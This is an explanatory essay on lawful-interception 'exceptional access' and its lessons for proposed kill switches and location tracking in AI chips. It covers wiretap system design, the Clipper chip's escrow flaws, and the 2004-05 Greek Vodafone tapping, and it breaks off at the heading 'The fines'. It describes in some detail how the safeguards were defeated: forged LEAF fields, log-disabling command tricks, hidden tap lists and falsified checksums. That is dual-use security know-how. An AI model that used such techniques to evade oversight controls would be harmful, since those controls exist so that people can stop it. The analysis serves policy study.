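# Hijacked wiretap systems and what they imply for kill switches and tracking in AI chips

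## What exceptional access is, and how a wiretap system is built

Exceptional access is a way into a system, built in for an authorised party such as the police, that ordinary users do not have and cannot refuse. Wiretapping is a familiar example. In most countries, police can take a court warrant to a phone company, whose own equipment then copies the suspect's calls. The suspect has no say and is not meant to notice. Since the early 2020s, legislators and researchers have proposed similar control over the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Proposals include a tracker that shows where a chip is and a way to stop the chip remotely, popularly called a "kill switch". If a manufacturer builds either into AI chips for a trusted authority, who else might come to use it?

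Most of the relevant experience comes from communications networks, and it is uneven. Unknown intruders tapped the Greek prime minister's phone in 2004–05 through a mobile network's interception functions. There is no known hijack of the Clipper chip, the US government's encryption device of the 1990s, although opponents of exceptional access still cite it as a warning. Only part of what the hackers known as Salt Typhoon did inside American carriers' wiretap systems is public.

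### Hijack, evasion and misuse

The phrase "exceptional access" goes back to a 1996 report of the US National Academy of Sciences. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists used it in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) to oppose government plans to require access to encrypted data. It covers situations that fall outside "the intended bounds of the original transaction". For example, two people on the phone have agreed to talk to each other, but not to have a third person listen, even lawfully.

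Officials who want such access tend to dislike the popular term "back door". James Comey, as director of the FBI, asked for a front door, with court orders and clear legal rules. The distinction is about legal permission. A mechanism can check a password or a key, but not whether the person holding it ought to have it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (2024), on his blog Schneier on Security, that the technical capability "cannot differentiate between good guys and bad guys".

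The caretaker of a block of flats may hold a master key for emergencies such as burst pipes and fires. A hijack is use of the mechanism by someone it was not built for, as when a burglar copies the key and enters a flat. Evasion is escape by the person or device the mechanism targets, as when a tenant fits a second bolt or keeps stolen goods elsewhere. Misuse is use by the authorised party beyond what the law or the stated purpose allows, as when the caretaker lets himself in to read the tenants' letters.

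Some cases seem to fit two categories, and it helps to ask who ended up using the wiretap system. If a phone company employee sells access to an outsider, the employee has betrayed the company's customers, but the outsider's spying is a hijack. If a police officer gets a tap put on his ex-wife's phone, that is misuse, even if he lied to a judge to get it.

Misuse by insiders, evasion by targets and hijacking by outsiders need different remedies, which sometimes work against each other. Logs and court oversight may restrain an insider, but they do little to stop an outsider who has gained access. Preventing targets from evading a wiretap also makes it more valuable to a hijacker, because the targets can't evade the hijacker either. The same is true of any mechanism that its targets cannot refuse. Bates, Butler and colleagues observed in *Accountable Wiretapping* that engineers had often built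 American wiretaps on the assumption that operators are trustworthy and targets don't try to evade surveillance. Even if both assumptions held, an outsider could still take over the controls.

### The parts of a wiretap system

Carriers carry out wiretaps in their own exchanges. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires them to modify their equipment to make wiretaps possible wherever that is reasonably achievable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. *The Athens Affair* (2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis's reconstruction of the Greek case, explains that GSM mobile networks encrypt the radio link between handset and base station but not the call as it crosses the company's core network. Whoever controls the exchange can therefore listen without breaking any encryption.

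Their account covers the AXE, an exchange made by the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. 3GPP, the international body behind the mobile standards, maintains the present-day counterpart, a specification for 4G and 5G networks. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, republishes it, most recently in July 2026. The newer design splits the work among more components, but someone who knew the old layout would understand it.

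The lowest layer of a wiretap system does the copying. In the AXE, this is done by software called the remote-control equipment subsystem. When a tapped phone makes a call, the software duplicates the speech as it passes through the exchange and sends the duplicate to the police on a separate line. 3GPP calls this function a "point of interception", and a modern network has many of them because calls, text messages and internet traffic pass through different equipment. They produce both the content and what 3GPP calls "intercept related information", which is roughly the record of who contacted whom, when, and in some cases from where. An intruder who controls this layer gets both, as the call happens, for any phone they choose. They don't need a warrant, because the function copies the communications of every number on its list, no matter who added it.

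Normally the list comes from the management system. On the AXE, a phone company employee receives the court order and starts the tap by filling in a dialog box. In the 3GPP (2025) version of the standard, the warrant may arrive electronically or manually. It includes the target's identifier, the kind of interception (call data, content or both), the delivery address for the results, and a reference that links the results to the warrant. The carrier's administration function turns this into instructions for the points of interception, keeps the master record, and ends the tap when the warrant expires.

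The quietest thing an intruder can do here is read. According to 3GPP's *LI security and deployment considerations* (LI stands for lawful interception), the target list is the most sensitive information in the system. Abelson and colleagues mention Chinese agents who hacked into Google and looked through its database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out whom the Americans were watching. Without listening to any calls, a spy service can learn from such a list which of its people to pull out.

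An intruder who can also write to the system can add a target and have the results sent to his own address, or end a tap that the police are running. How much else he can reach depends on compartmentalisation, the division of a system into parts so that a break-in at one does not open the rest. In *A Malfeasant Design for Lawful Interception* (2006), Spinellis named the lack of compartmentalisation as the major problem with Ericsson's management system.

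Carriers must decide how widely to distribute the target list, and each option has drawbacks. A carrier can load the full list onto every point of interception. The network then recognises a target as soon as the phone connects, but one compromised node leaks the whole list. 3GPP calls this choice "the simplest, and arguably the riskiest". Alternatively, the carrier can keep the list in one place and have each point of interception check every phone as it arrives. The phone may do things the warrant covers before the answer comes back, so the carrier must either briefly delay every customer's connection or store everyone's events and delete those of non-targets. Most jurisdictions legally require complete interception, which favours distributing the list, but a security engineer would rather keep it in one place.

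The next part is the log, which records who did what on the system and when. A 2025 working draft from 3GPP has logging on by default, requires that unauthorised people can neither read nor change the logs, and provides for sending copies to several destinations. It lets the carrier decide which events to log and how long to keep the records. Steven Bellovin, who co-wrote *Keys under doormats*, concluded in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that logs matter to everyone who designs or runs a system, because the ones that prove useful may not have been meant for security.

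Ericsson's design also let an auditor compare the management system's list of requested taps with the exchange's list of running taps. A running tap that nobody requested is a good sign of an intruder. But if the intruder entered his target's number through the management system, it appears on both lists and the audit finds nothing wrong. To catch him, someone must compare the carrier's lists with the warrants that the police hold. The ETSI edition makes this possible because the carrier and the agency share an identifier for each warrant, and the carrier answers the agency's audit requests. An intruder who controls the exchange's software can also falsify the exchange's own list. Control over the records therefore helps him hide, which can let him listen for much longer.

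The last part of the system is the delivery link. A component that the standard calls the mediation and delivery function puts the raw copies into an agreed format and sends them to a police monitoring facility, with call data on one connection and content on another. An intruder on this link could collect the output of the taps that pass over it without touching the exchange, but only for people the police already watch. If he could also change the delivery addresses, he could send himself a copy without interrupting the police's, since the standard lets a single tap feed several facilities. 3GPP provides for a notice to the monitoring facility whenever a tap starts, changes or stops. Carriers' equipment must support this notice, but its use is optional. The notice goes to the facility that receives the tap, so an intruder who set up a new tap with his own address would presumably receive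 it.

### Keys, signatures and signed updates

Many of the safeguards in systems like these, and nearly all of those in the proposals for chips, rely on keys. An encryption key is a long number that a computer uses to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The scrambling method is usually public, so security depends on keeping the key secret. Anyone who obtains a copy of the key can read whatever its owner can read, and the owner may never find out.

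Good modern practice is therefore to keep few copies of keys and to delete them soon. Abelson and colleagues describe forward secrecy, in which software deletes each decryption key immediately after use, so that a thief who later steals a server's key cannot open earlier messages. Exceptional access conflicts with this practice. In key escrow, a third party stores a copy of a key so that the government can decrypt messages, and the stored keys must be both extremely secret and always available. Security engineers would normally protect such valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders. Abelson and colleagues think neither is practical here, because the police want access quickly.

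A digital signature uses keys to show where a message came from. The owner keeps one key, the signing key, private and publishes a matching public key. A computer calculates the signature, a string of characters, from the message and the signing key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one letter of the message has changed. Phone companies already use signatures against faked caller numbers. As ETSI describes the scheme, the caller's company signs the call and the recipient's company verifies the signature. Each company also has a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority that a particular public key belongs to that company.

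What a valid signature establishes is fairly narrow: someone used this signing key on exactly this message. It does not establish who.

Manufacturers protect software in the same way, by putting a public key into each device at the factory so that it installs only updates whose signature passes the check. (Phone technicians also use checksums, short codes calculated from a program, to see whether it has changed. A checksum involves no secret, so anyone who alters the program can calculate a new one to match.) Signatures can also protect shutdown commands and expiring licences, which are signed permissions that a chip's owner must keep renewing to prevent the chip from slowing or stopping. A signed message stays valid if somebody records it and sends it again later, so designers add a date, the device's serial number, or a number that works only once.

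With all this in place, someone without the signing key has practically no chance of forging an update or a command. Security then depends on protecting the key, and the people and machines that can get something signed with it. A thief who has the key can command every device that trusts it. Wiretap systems concentrate trust in much the same way. The administration function in 3GPP's standard also issues the certificates that the interception components use to recognise one another, so an intruder there might be able to pass off his own component as genuine.

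### Why governments want control over AI chips

The more immediate reason is export policy. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a licence does not show where a chip went after a reseller in a third country took delivery. This has led to interest in location verification, a check that an exported chip is still where its licence allows. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require such checks. The other reason is emergencies. Developers train the largest AI models on many thousands of chips in data centres, and a government could intervene through those chips if an AI system became dangerous or somebody put it to catastrophic use. Proposals for remote disabling and expiring licences are meant to make this possible.

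Either kind of control assumes an authorised party that is honest and can keep the mechanism to itself. A foreign buyer may worry most about honesty, for example whether Washington would misuse the control by switching off an ally's data centre during a trade dispute. The cases from Greece, from American carriers and from hijacked remote-disable systems mainly concern whether the authorised party can keep others from using the mechanism. Abelson and colleagues make the same distinction about the holders of escrowed keys. A malicious insider may abuse or leak a key, but even an honest agency has to be competent, because a successful attack on one that is not could bring catastrophic loss. An attack on a wiretap system exposes conversations and target lists, while an attack on a switch in AI chips could stop the owners from using their machines.

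## The Clipper chip: escrowed keys and the flaw found in 1994

### How the plan arose

If two telephones encrypt a call before it reaches the exchange, a wiretap there gives the police only the encrypted signal. In 1992 AT&T, the American telephone company, announced a product that would have made such encryption easy. The TSD-3600 plugged in between an ordinary telephone and its handset, turned speech into digits, and encrypted them with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government had published in the 1970s. If both callers had one, eavesdroppers, lawful or not, had no practical way to follow the conversation.

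The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government and designs its ciphers, hurriedly drew up an alternative. Matt Blaze, who had just started as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, described the resulting deal in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). AT&T would replace DES with a new chip called Clipper, which had a stronger cipher and a way for the police to decrypt calls. In return, the government would buy a large number of the devices.

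The public heard nothing of this for months. *The Clipper Papers*, an index of documents that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained through freedom-of-information requests, lists a top-secret FBI memo of 23 December 1992 on using the chip in AT&T's device. In February 1993 the FBI's director, William Sessions, sent the White House a briefing, *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), saying he expected the government to buy 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each, roughly half of what the FBI was paying for comparable secure telephones. The $9 million would most likely come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

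The Clinton administration announced the Clipper plan in April 1993. It was voluntary, and Americans could still use encryption of any strength within the country. The pressure on industry came from export law, which classed encryption as a munition. A manufacturer needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the government indicated that it would not license products it could not break. Jarvis and Martin note in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that companies which could have made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners often made only the weak one. Clipper products would be both strong and exportable. AT&T recalled its DES models and announced a Clipper version, the TSD-3600E, when the government announced the chip.

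### Three keys and a 128-bit field

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, was secret, and the NSA allowed it only inside tamper-resistant chips. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key. They could do this without revealing the key to an eavesdropper who recorded the whole negotiation. Each telephone passed the key to its Clipper chip, which used it to encrypt and decrypt the conversation.

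Up to this point Clipper was an ordinary encryption device. But each chip also had a unit key, which belonged to that chip alone and which its maker, a company called Mykotronx, had programmed into it permanently. All Clipper chips that could talk to one another also shared a single family key. At the start of a call, the chip assembled a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, from three parts:

| Part | Length | Contents |
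|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Identifies the chip that produced the field |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | The key to this call, encrypted with that chip's unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | A short code for checking the field, which depends on the session key |

The chip then encrypted all 128 bits with the family key and sent the result, the LEAF, down the line ahead of the conversation. To stop people from leaving out the LEAF, the designers made the receiving chip decrypt nothing until it had received one that passed its check.

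The government kept a copy of every 80-bit unit key, divided into two shares. An escrow agency in the Department of Commerce held one share, and another in the Treasury held the other. Each share was also 80 bits long, and the key came from combining them by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If one share begins 0110 and the other 1101, the key begins 1011. Somebody who has only one share knows nothing about the key, since the missing share could turn it into any key. If each agency had instead held half of the key's bits, a dishonest official would have had only the other 40 to guess.

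Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, sets out how an agent with a warrant would decrypt a call:

1. She records the call through an ordinary wiretap, including the LEAF.
2. She decrypts the LEAF with the family key, which reveals the chip's serial number. The session key is still encrypted.
3. She sends the serial number to the two escrow agencies and certifies that she has legal authority for the tap. Each agency returns its share of the unit key.
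4. She combines the shares by exclusive-or.
5. She decrypts the session key with the unit key, and the conversation with the session key.

For later calls from the same chip, she could skip the agencies and listen live. Both telephones used the same session key, so she needed the unit key of only one.

A chip's unit key never changed, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt any past call they had recorded from that chip and every future call until the owner threw the chip away. The government planned equipment that would delete the key when the warrant expired, but the interim model relied on staff to delete it by hand. The family key was less powerful but more widely distributed. An eavesdropper who had it could read the serial numbers from passing calls and track which chips were in use, without asking the escrow agencies for anything.

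The complete list of unit keys was the most valuable target. Sessions told the White House that the list gave access to all devices secured by Clipper, and that its compromise "could allow unauthorized access". He also described the precautions the government would take when making the keys. Two parties would each generate a random number on a separate laptop and bring it on a floppy disk to a workstation in a secure room at Mykotronx. The workstation would combine the numbers and use the result to generate a key for each chip. Staff would then destroy the disks and erase the workstation's memory. Until they did, that one workstation could produce whole keys, whatever the agencies later did with their shares.

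### Blaze's forged fields

NSA staff visited Bell Laboratories to explain the system, and Blaze and his colleague Steven Bellovin asked, half joking, if they could post a summary on the internet. The NSA agreed. A week after the summary appeared, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters, and he came home with samples of the hardware, a card called Tessera. He had asked if he could publish whatever he found, and the NSA had agreed.

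Tessera was a card designed to fit a laptop's expansion slot and encrypt email and files. Its chip, Capstone, used the same escrow scheme as Clipper and had some extra functions. Blaze could experiment on the card much more easily than on AT&T's telephone device, because he could write software that sent data straight to the chip and see what came back.

Matt Blaze tested how the chip kept people from using Skipjack without sending a usable law enforcement access field (LEAF). The receiving chip rejected a valid LEAF if he flipped any single bit, and it rejected one left over from an earlier session key. The check therefore covered the whole LEAF and depended on the current session key. But the receiving chip had the session key and the family key, not the sender's unit key, so it could not confirm that the 80 bits in the LEAF were the session key in encrypted form. It could only verify the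 16-bit checksum.

Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible values. If somebody feeds the chip 128 random bits, the chip decrypts them with the family key into 128 different random bits, and the part in the checksum's position has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. The forger doesn't need to know the family key or the checksum formula. He can use his own card for testing, since it will accept or reject any field he gives it, and on average he will need 65,536 tries. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds per try:

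65,536 × 38 milliseconds = 2,490,368 milliseconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

That is an average, and by the same arithmetic more than a third of searches would take longer. But the work divides almost perfectly among several cards, and with 60 of them Blaze expected a result in under 45 seconds.

The recipient's device accepts the forged LEAF and decrypts the message normally, so the recipient need not know about the forgery. A wiretapping agent finds a LEAF with a correct checksum, but the serial number and session key are random digits. She would probably notice, because a genuine serial number included a code for the manufacturer, but she still couldn't read the message. Blaze built the attack into his own file-storage program, which worked exactly like the compliant version apart from the delay. The attack was practical for email, faxes and stored files, which can wait, but useless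 for telephone calls. Callers won't wait 42 minutes to connect, and the forger can't start searching early because the telephones choose the session key only when the call begins.

Two people who were both willing to cheat didn't need to search for a LEAF that the chip would accept. Encryption usually starts from a random value, and the chip accepted that value only with a matching LEAF. Blaze realised that a recipient could have his own chip generate a starting value and a LEAF for the agreed session key, then feed both back to it. This value would differ from the sender's, but in some common modes of encryption a wrong starting value garbles only the first block of the message, so the sender could put a dummy block in front. The sender never transmitted his own LEAF. The police would see that it was missing, but that would not help them decrypt the message.

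A 32-bit checksum would have stopped the random search, since a single card working at Blaze's speed would have needed about five years. But the 128-bit field had no spare room. Blaze suggested making room by dropping 16 bits of the encrypted session key and letting the police find them by trial and error, which he thought would add a few seconds at most. Enlarging the field would have meant re-engineering much of the system. Slowing the check to two seconds would have made the search about 50 times longer, but honest users would have had to wait as well. The chip could also have locked itself after too many bad fields, but then anyone able to inject noise into a user's line could have triggered the lock.

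### The government's reply

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued the standard behind Clipper, responded on 2 June 1994 and later issued a technical fact sheet. Ferguson (1994), in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (the popular name for Blaze's attack), forwarded both to a mailing list of privacy activists. NIST agreed that an average search took 65,536 tries and could finish in "less than an hour", and claimed that the designers had known this from the beginning. Equipment makers had at first opposed any checksum, fearing that a noisy line would corrupt the LEAF and block legitimate calls. They then accepted one on condition that the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the serial number took 32, up from 25 to make room for more manufacturers, which left 16 for the checksum.

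NIST considered 16 bits sufficient for telephone calls. It also said that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption underneath Clipper's. This is a sensible reply to Blaze, but it amounts to conceding that Clipper's access mechanism would never have worked against people trying to evade it. NIST added that the NSA had already built extra safeguards into the production version of Tessera.

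An AT&T spokesman offered a different defence, telling CyberWire Dispatch (1994), an online newsletter, that the weakness did not exist in Clipper applications because users could not get at the LEAF. Blaze had indeed tested Tessera, not the telephone device, but the spokesman acknowledged that Clipper itself had never been tested in this way.

### Other people's fields

In 1995 the cryptographers Frankel and Yung reported in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* that they had tested a pair of Clipper chips of the type used in AT&T's device. They found that one user could send messages with somebody else's LEAF attached, which they called squeezing.

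Suppose that Alice has an encrypted session with Bob, a criminal. Bob's chip necessarily receives Alice's LEAF. A chip that encrypts a message normally chooses its own starting value and produces its own LEAF, so Bob leaves his chip in decryption mode and loads Alice's starting value and LEAF, which the chip accepts because they match the session key. He then has the chip "decrypt" a string of zeros. In the mode that these chips used, this produces the stream of bits that would scramble a message, and Bob can combine that stream with his own message. He sends the result with Alice's LEAF in front. When the police decrypt the LEAF, they find Alice's serial number and ask the escrow agencies for her unit key.

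The police can read Bob's message, but it leads them to Alice and gets her key released, after which they can decrypt anything she sends. For the attack to work, Bob must be able to reuse the session key he shared with Alice. This is easy under some ways of agreeing on keys and hard under others, where he needs an accomplice. Still, Frankel and Yung imagined a gang running a premium-rate telephone line to collect fields from callers who cared about their privacy.

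They also had a method for two criminals working together. The criminals calculate a second key from their real one, generate LEAFs for the second key, and transmit those. Each then substitutes a genuine LEAF before his own chip does its check. Everything looks correct to the police, except that the decrypted call is gibberish. The method is fast enough for live conversation and doesn't depend on the length of the checksum, so neither a longer checksum nor a lockout would have stopped it. NIST's assurance about telephone calls therefore held only if at least one party was using the device honestly.

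Frankel and Yung also judged that the lockout might make Clipper unsuitable for uses where the device had to be available at all times, such as ambulance and police services, because an attacker could trigger it on purpose.

### Objections, and the end of the plan

Much of the opposition was unrelated to LEAFs. Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption the government had said it could read. Supporters answered that criminals are often careless, and that a secure call needs compatible equipment at both ends, so if Clipper became the normal product, anyone using something else would have few people to call securely. It was also hard to show that Clipper was needed. As late as September 1994, the FBI had not cited a single case in which encryption had hampered an investigation.

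The legal objections concerned misuse. Congress had never voted on the plan. NIST issued Clipper as a voluntary federal standard, kept its technical core classified, and dismissed many of the hundreds of comments it received, reasoning that a voluntary standard could do no harm. The attorney general could rewrite the escrow agencies' procedures at any time without telling anyone. The agencies had to see a certificate of legal authority before releasing a key, but they did not have to check whether it was sound. The procedures expressly gave no rights to people under surveillance. Splitting each key between two agencies protected against one corrupt official, but both agencies answered to the president, who could have ordered them to combine their shares.

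Few critics believed the plan would stay voluntary. Jarvis and Martin quote a classified FBI report from 1992 that favoured prohibiting cryptography the police could not decrypt. The administration said it would not propose such a law. Louis Freeh, who succeeded Sessions at the FBI, said the voluntary policy would have to change if, in five years, everything the bureau heard was encrypted.

AT&T was the only company to release a full Clipper product. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the initial price of a programmed chip as $26, but the finished device sold for over $1,000, at a time when software was making encryption nearly free. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, notes on a surviving unit, the government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. By 1996 Clipper had failed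 for lack of customers. Officials tried to revive escrow under the name "key recovery", then gave up, and by the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules.

Blaze thinks his paper may have hurried Clipper's end, but that escrow would have failed anyway because of the cost of the hardware and the difficulty of protecting the keys. Jarvis and Martin interviewed people who had been involved and concluded that the deciding factor was the technology industry's argument that escrow would hurt its sales around the world. The argument was plausible, since a foreign company had little reason to buy a telephone that Washington could listen to. The evidence that this one factor decided the outcome is weaker, because only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached took part, and Jarvis and Martin warn that some may have been defending their own records. The government was also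 losing in court. In 1996 a federal judge held that the source code of an encryption program was speech under the First Amendment, and later ruled against the export controls.

### Clipper as a precedent

Blaze showed that a device's owner could evade police surveillance. No theft from the key database has ever come to light, though critics feared it and the FBI itself acknowledged the danger.

This is weak evidence about whether the agencies could have kept the keys safe. The keys covered only a few thousand telephones, most of them still in their boxes, so spies had little reason to steal them. If Clipper had become the standard for American business, as the government hoped, foreign intelligence services would have had a strong reason to try.

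NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, cited Clipper in its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* as a historical lesson against building in remote controls. According to the company, researchers discovered flaws in Clipper that could "allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". Blaze did not find that outsiders could break in through the access built in for police, though a reader would probably take the quote that way. He stated that his methods did not let an attacker read encrypted messages, and suggested that they made users safer in one respect because they got rid of the LEAF.

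NVIDIA's sentence is accurate if the malicious parties are criminals who tamper with their own software, but then it describes a control that was too easy to escape. Blaze did warn that a user could defeat escrow with little more than a change to the software on his own computer, and that such modifications might spread over the internet. Frankel and Yung's results seem closer to what NVIDIA has in mind, because in their attacks an outsider could harm an innocent user by getting her key released to the police or, if the chips had a lockout, by shutting her device down. NVIDIA's other technical charge, that Clipper created central vulnerabilities which adversaries could exploit, is fair as a statement of risk.

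The evasion result is awkward for those who want controls in AI chips, though for a different reason than NVIDIA gives. Blaze got around the escrow without opening a chip or breaking its cipher. He owned the card, had plenty of time, and sent it inputs that its designers had allowed. A buyer trying to get around a control in an imported AI chip would start with the same advantages.

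## Greece, 2004–05: Vodafone's interception software used to tap the government

Nobody is known to have hijacked Clipper, but in Athens, ten years after Blaze's paper, intruders hijacked a wiretapping mechanism built for the police. It was part of the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, and the intruders used it for about seven months to listen in on the prime minister, several of his ministers and around a hundred other people.

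Much of what the public knows about the method comes from Prevelakis and Spinellis, who obtained the testimony given to a Greek parliamentary inquiry and read hundreds of pages of it. They also drew on reports by ADAE, a Greek authority set up in 2003 to protect the privacy of communications.

### Half of a wiretap system

Ericsson's wiretap software for its AXE exchanges had two parts. Vodafone had the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES), which copies the calls, but not the interception management system (IMS), which handles and lists the orders for taps. Ericsson sold the IMS as an option, and Vodafone had little use for it at the time because Greece had no legal procedure for such taps. The presidential decree that created one took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the intruders' software removed.

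The RES arrived anyway in a general upgrade, release R9.1 of the AXE software, which Vodafone's technicians installed in early 2003. An accompanying letter from Ericsson mentioned the interception function. (The Intercept's 2015 investigation *A Death in Athens* dates Ericsson's delivery a year earlier, to January 2002.) By the summer of 2004, the exchanges had held a working wiretap function for well over a year. Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to check its activity against, and presumably no employee assigned to monitor it.

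The interception function was supposed to be locked. Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the extra hardware, software and passwords needed to activate it. This kind of lock, which keeps customers from using features they haven't paid for, did not stop someone who could rewrite the exchange's software.

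### What the intruders added

A telephone exchange has to run for years without stopping, because a restart would cut off calls, including emergency calls. Ericsson therefore designed the AXE so that technicians could change its programs while they ran. The software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with a small spare area for corrections. To change what a block does, a technician overwrites one instruction with a jump to the spare area and puts the new instructions there. The intruders used this ordinary repair method on 29 blocks, adding the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code.

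The new code used the RES directly to start taps. When a phone on the intruders' list made or received a call, the exchange set up the same kind of connection as for a lawful wiretap, but sent a copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, which investigators later called the shadow phones. The shadow phones also received automatic text messages with the target's location and other details of the call. Anyone holding a shadow phone could listen or attach a recorder. No recordings have been found, so it is unclear how many of the calls anyone heard.

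The intruders put much of their work into concealment. An exchange normally enters every tapped number in an official register, but their code kept its numbers in two areas of memory hidden from the rest of the exchange. When a technician asked for a list of active blocks, the interception blocks were left out. Technicians normally verify a block's checksum before they patch it, but they noticed nothing wrong. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had altered the command that prints the checksums.

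The intruders also needed a way back in to change the list of targets, so their code added a new user name and password. They also modified the part of the exchange that reads operators' commands. Typing six spaces after a harmless command now switched off the transaction log and the alarm that warned when the log stopped. Whoever typed it could then give interception commands without leaving a record. Software that changes an operating system and hides the change is called a rootkit, and Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier one on a special-purpose machine like a telephone exchange.

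The preparations took about two months. Somebody registered the first five shadow phones in early June 2004 and the other nine on 4 August. The intruders installed the software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August and began loading target numbers on 9 August, four days before the opening ceremony of the Athens Olympics. They removed some of the software on 28 September, after the Paralympics, but installed new code within a week, according to The Intercept's reading of an ADAE report. They added a fourth exchange in late October.

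### Who was tapped, and for how long

The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* reports 106 targets. They included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, and Greece's European commissioner. The intruders also listened to senior civil servants, the navy's general staff, people in the governing party, journalists, peace activists, members of civil rights groups, and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Smith (2006) reported in *Vodafone's 'tappers' named* that ADAE calculated the software could have tapped around 4,000 subscribers.

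When the Greek government made the affair public in February 2006, it dated the tapping from June 2004. The first shadow phones appeared that June, but in Prevelakis and Spinellis's timeline the exchanges had no rogue software before August. The shadow phones made their last calls by 4 March 2005, so the taps ran for just under seven months.

### Lost text messages

On the evening of 24 January 2005, the intruders updated their software on the fourth exchange. They had not yet used that exchange to listen to anyone, and were setting up two test numbers on it. A mistake in the update stopped text messages from another operator's customers from getting through, hundreds of messages according to The Intercept, and the exchange automatically sent Vodafone a failure report. The fault looked unusual but harmless, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause.

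Ericsson's engineers began with the dumps, copies of an exchange's entire memory that it saves at regular intervals for use in repairs. In them they found the two areas with the lists of phone numbers, and then the code. The code was in binary, so they had to reconstruct something like the original program and run it in a simulation to see what it did. The intruders had falsified what an operator saw on the screen of a live exchange, but not the dumps, which engineers could read on another machine. The engineers then used older dumps to work out when the taps had been running, which numbers they covered, and who had spoken to whom and for how long.

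The work took more than five weeks, during which the tapping continued. Somebody added credit to the shadow phones on 27 January and again on 18 February. On 11 February Vodafone upgraded one of the exchanges to the next release, R10, which happened to erase the intruders' code there.

Ericsson told Vodafone on 4 March that it had found unauthorised software. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, had them remove it. He later said "the company had to react immediately". On 9 March Costas Tsalikidis, the company's network planning manager, was found dead. On 10 March Koronias took a list of the tapped numbers to the minister of public order and the head of the prime minister's political office, and the prime minister learned that his number was on it. The public did not learn of the tapping for almost eleven more months.

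### The evidence that was lost

Koronias had gone to politicians, and Vodafone did not contact the police or ADAE directly. By then Vodafone had removed the software, losing the best chance of catching anyone. If Vodafone had left it running, the police could have monitored the shadow phones and traced them while they were in use. Yiannis Korandis, the head of Greece's intelligence service, told investigators that the removal meant "our hands were tied".

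Prevelakis and Spinellis also blame the removal for almost certainly alerting the intruders. But in their own timeline, the shadow phones went silent on 4 March, the day Ericsson reported to Vodafone and three days before anyone touched the software. That may be a coincidence, but it would also fit a leak from someone who knew about Ericsson's report. If there was a leak, a more patient response might not have caught anybody either.

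Other evidence disappeared through routine:

- The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days, because billing data competed for the same disk space and Vodafone considered it more important.
- In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchange management system. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and nobody had made the backups that company policy required.
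- Vodafone also destroyed the visitors' book covering the period of the faulty update, once its six-month retention period had run out. According to an official report, the last person to enter that exchange before the messages failed had a visitor's badge.

The police could have seized the equipment. They mostly interviewed employees and accepted what Vodafone gave them, apparently because they feared disrupting the network.

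### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

Tsalikidis was 38 and about to marry. His mother found him hanged in his flat the day after the removal order. He was responsible for accepting Ericsson's software on Vodafone's behalf and met Ericsson's representatives every month, so he could have been an accomplice, the person who discovered the intrusion, or neither. His brother later told The Intercept that Tsalikidis had mentioned antennas that seemed overworked in his notebooks from October and November 2004, and that these turned out to be the ones carrying the shadow phones' traffic.

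The Greek authorities treated the death as suicide. A prosecutor closed the file in 2006 after finding no sign of a crime against the dead man, although he considered the death causally linked to the wiretapping. The authorities exhumed the body in 2012 at the family's request. Examiners found no poison but did find a broken bone in the neck. They could not tell whether it broke before or after death, and two of three coroners called the cause of death unclear. A prosecutor closed the case again in 2014 without explaining why these findings did not change the outcome.

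In *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this second investigation had breached the state's duty to investigate the death properly, and awarded the family €50,000. The court did not find that anyone had killed him, but it called suicide "only one of the possible explanations". A Greek prosecutor then brought murder charges against unknown perpetrators, as iNFOnews' *Greek phone executive's death in wiretap case ruled murder* reported. The headline goes too far, since a charge does not establish that he was murdered. Nobody has established that Tsalikidis had any part in the tapping.

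### The fines

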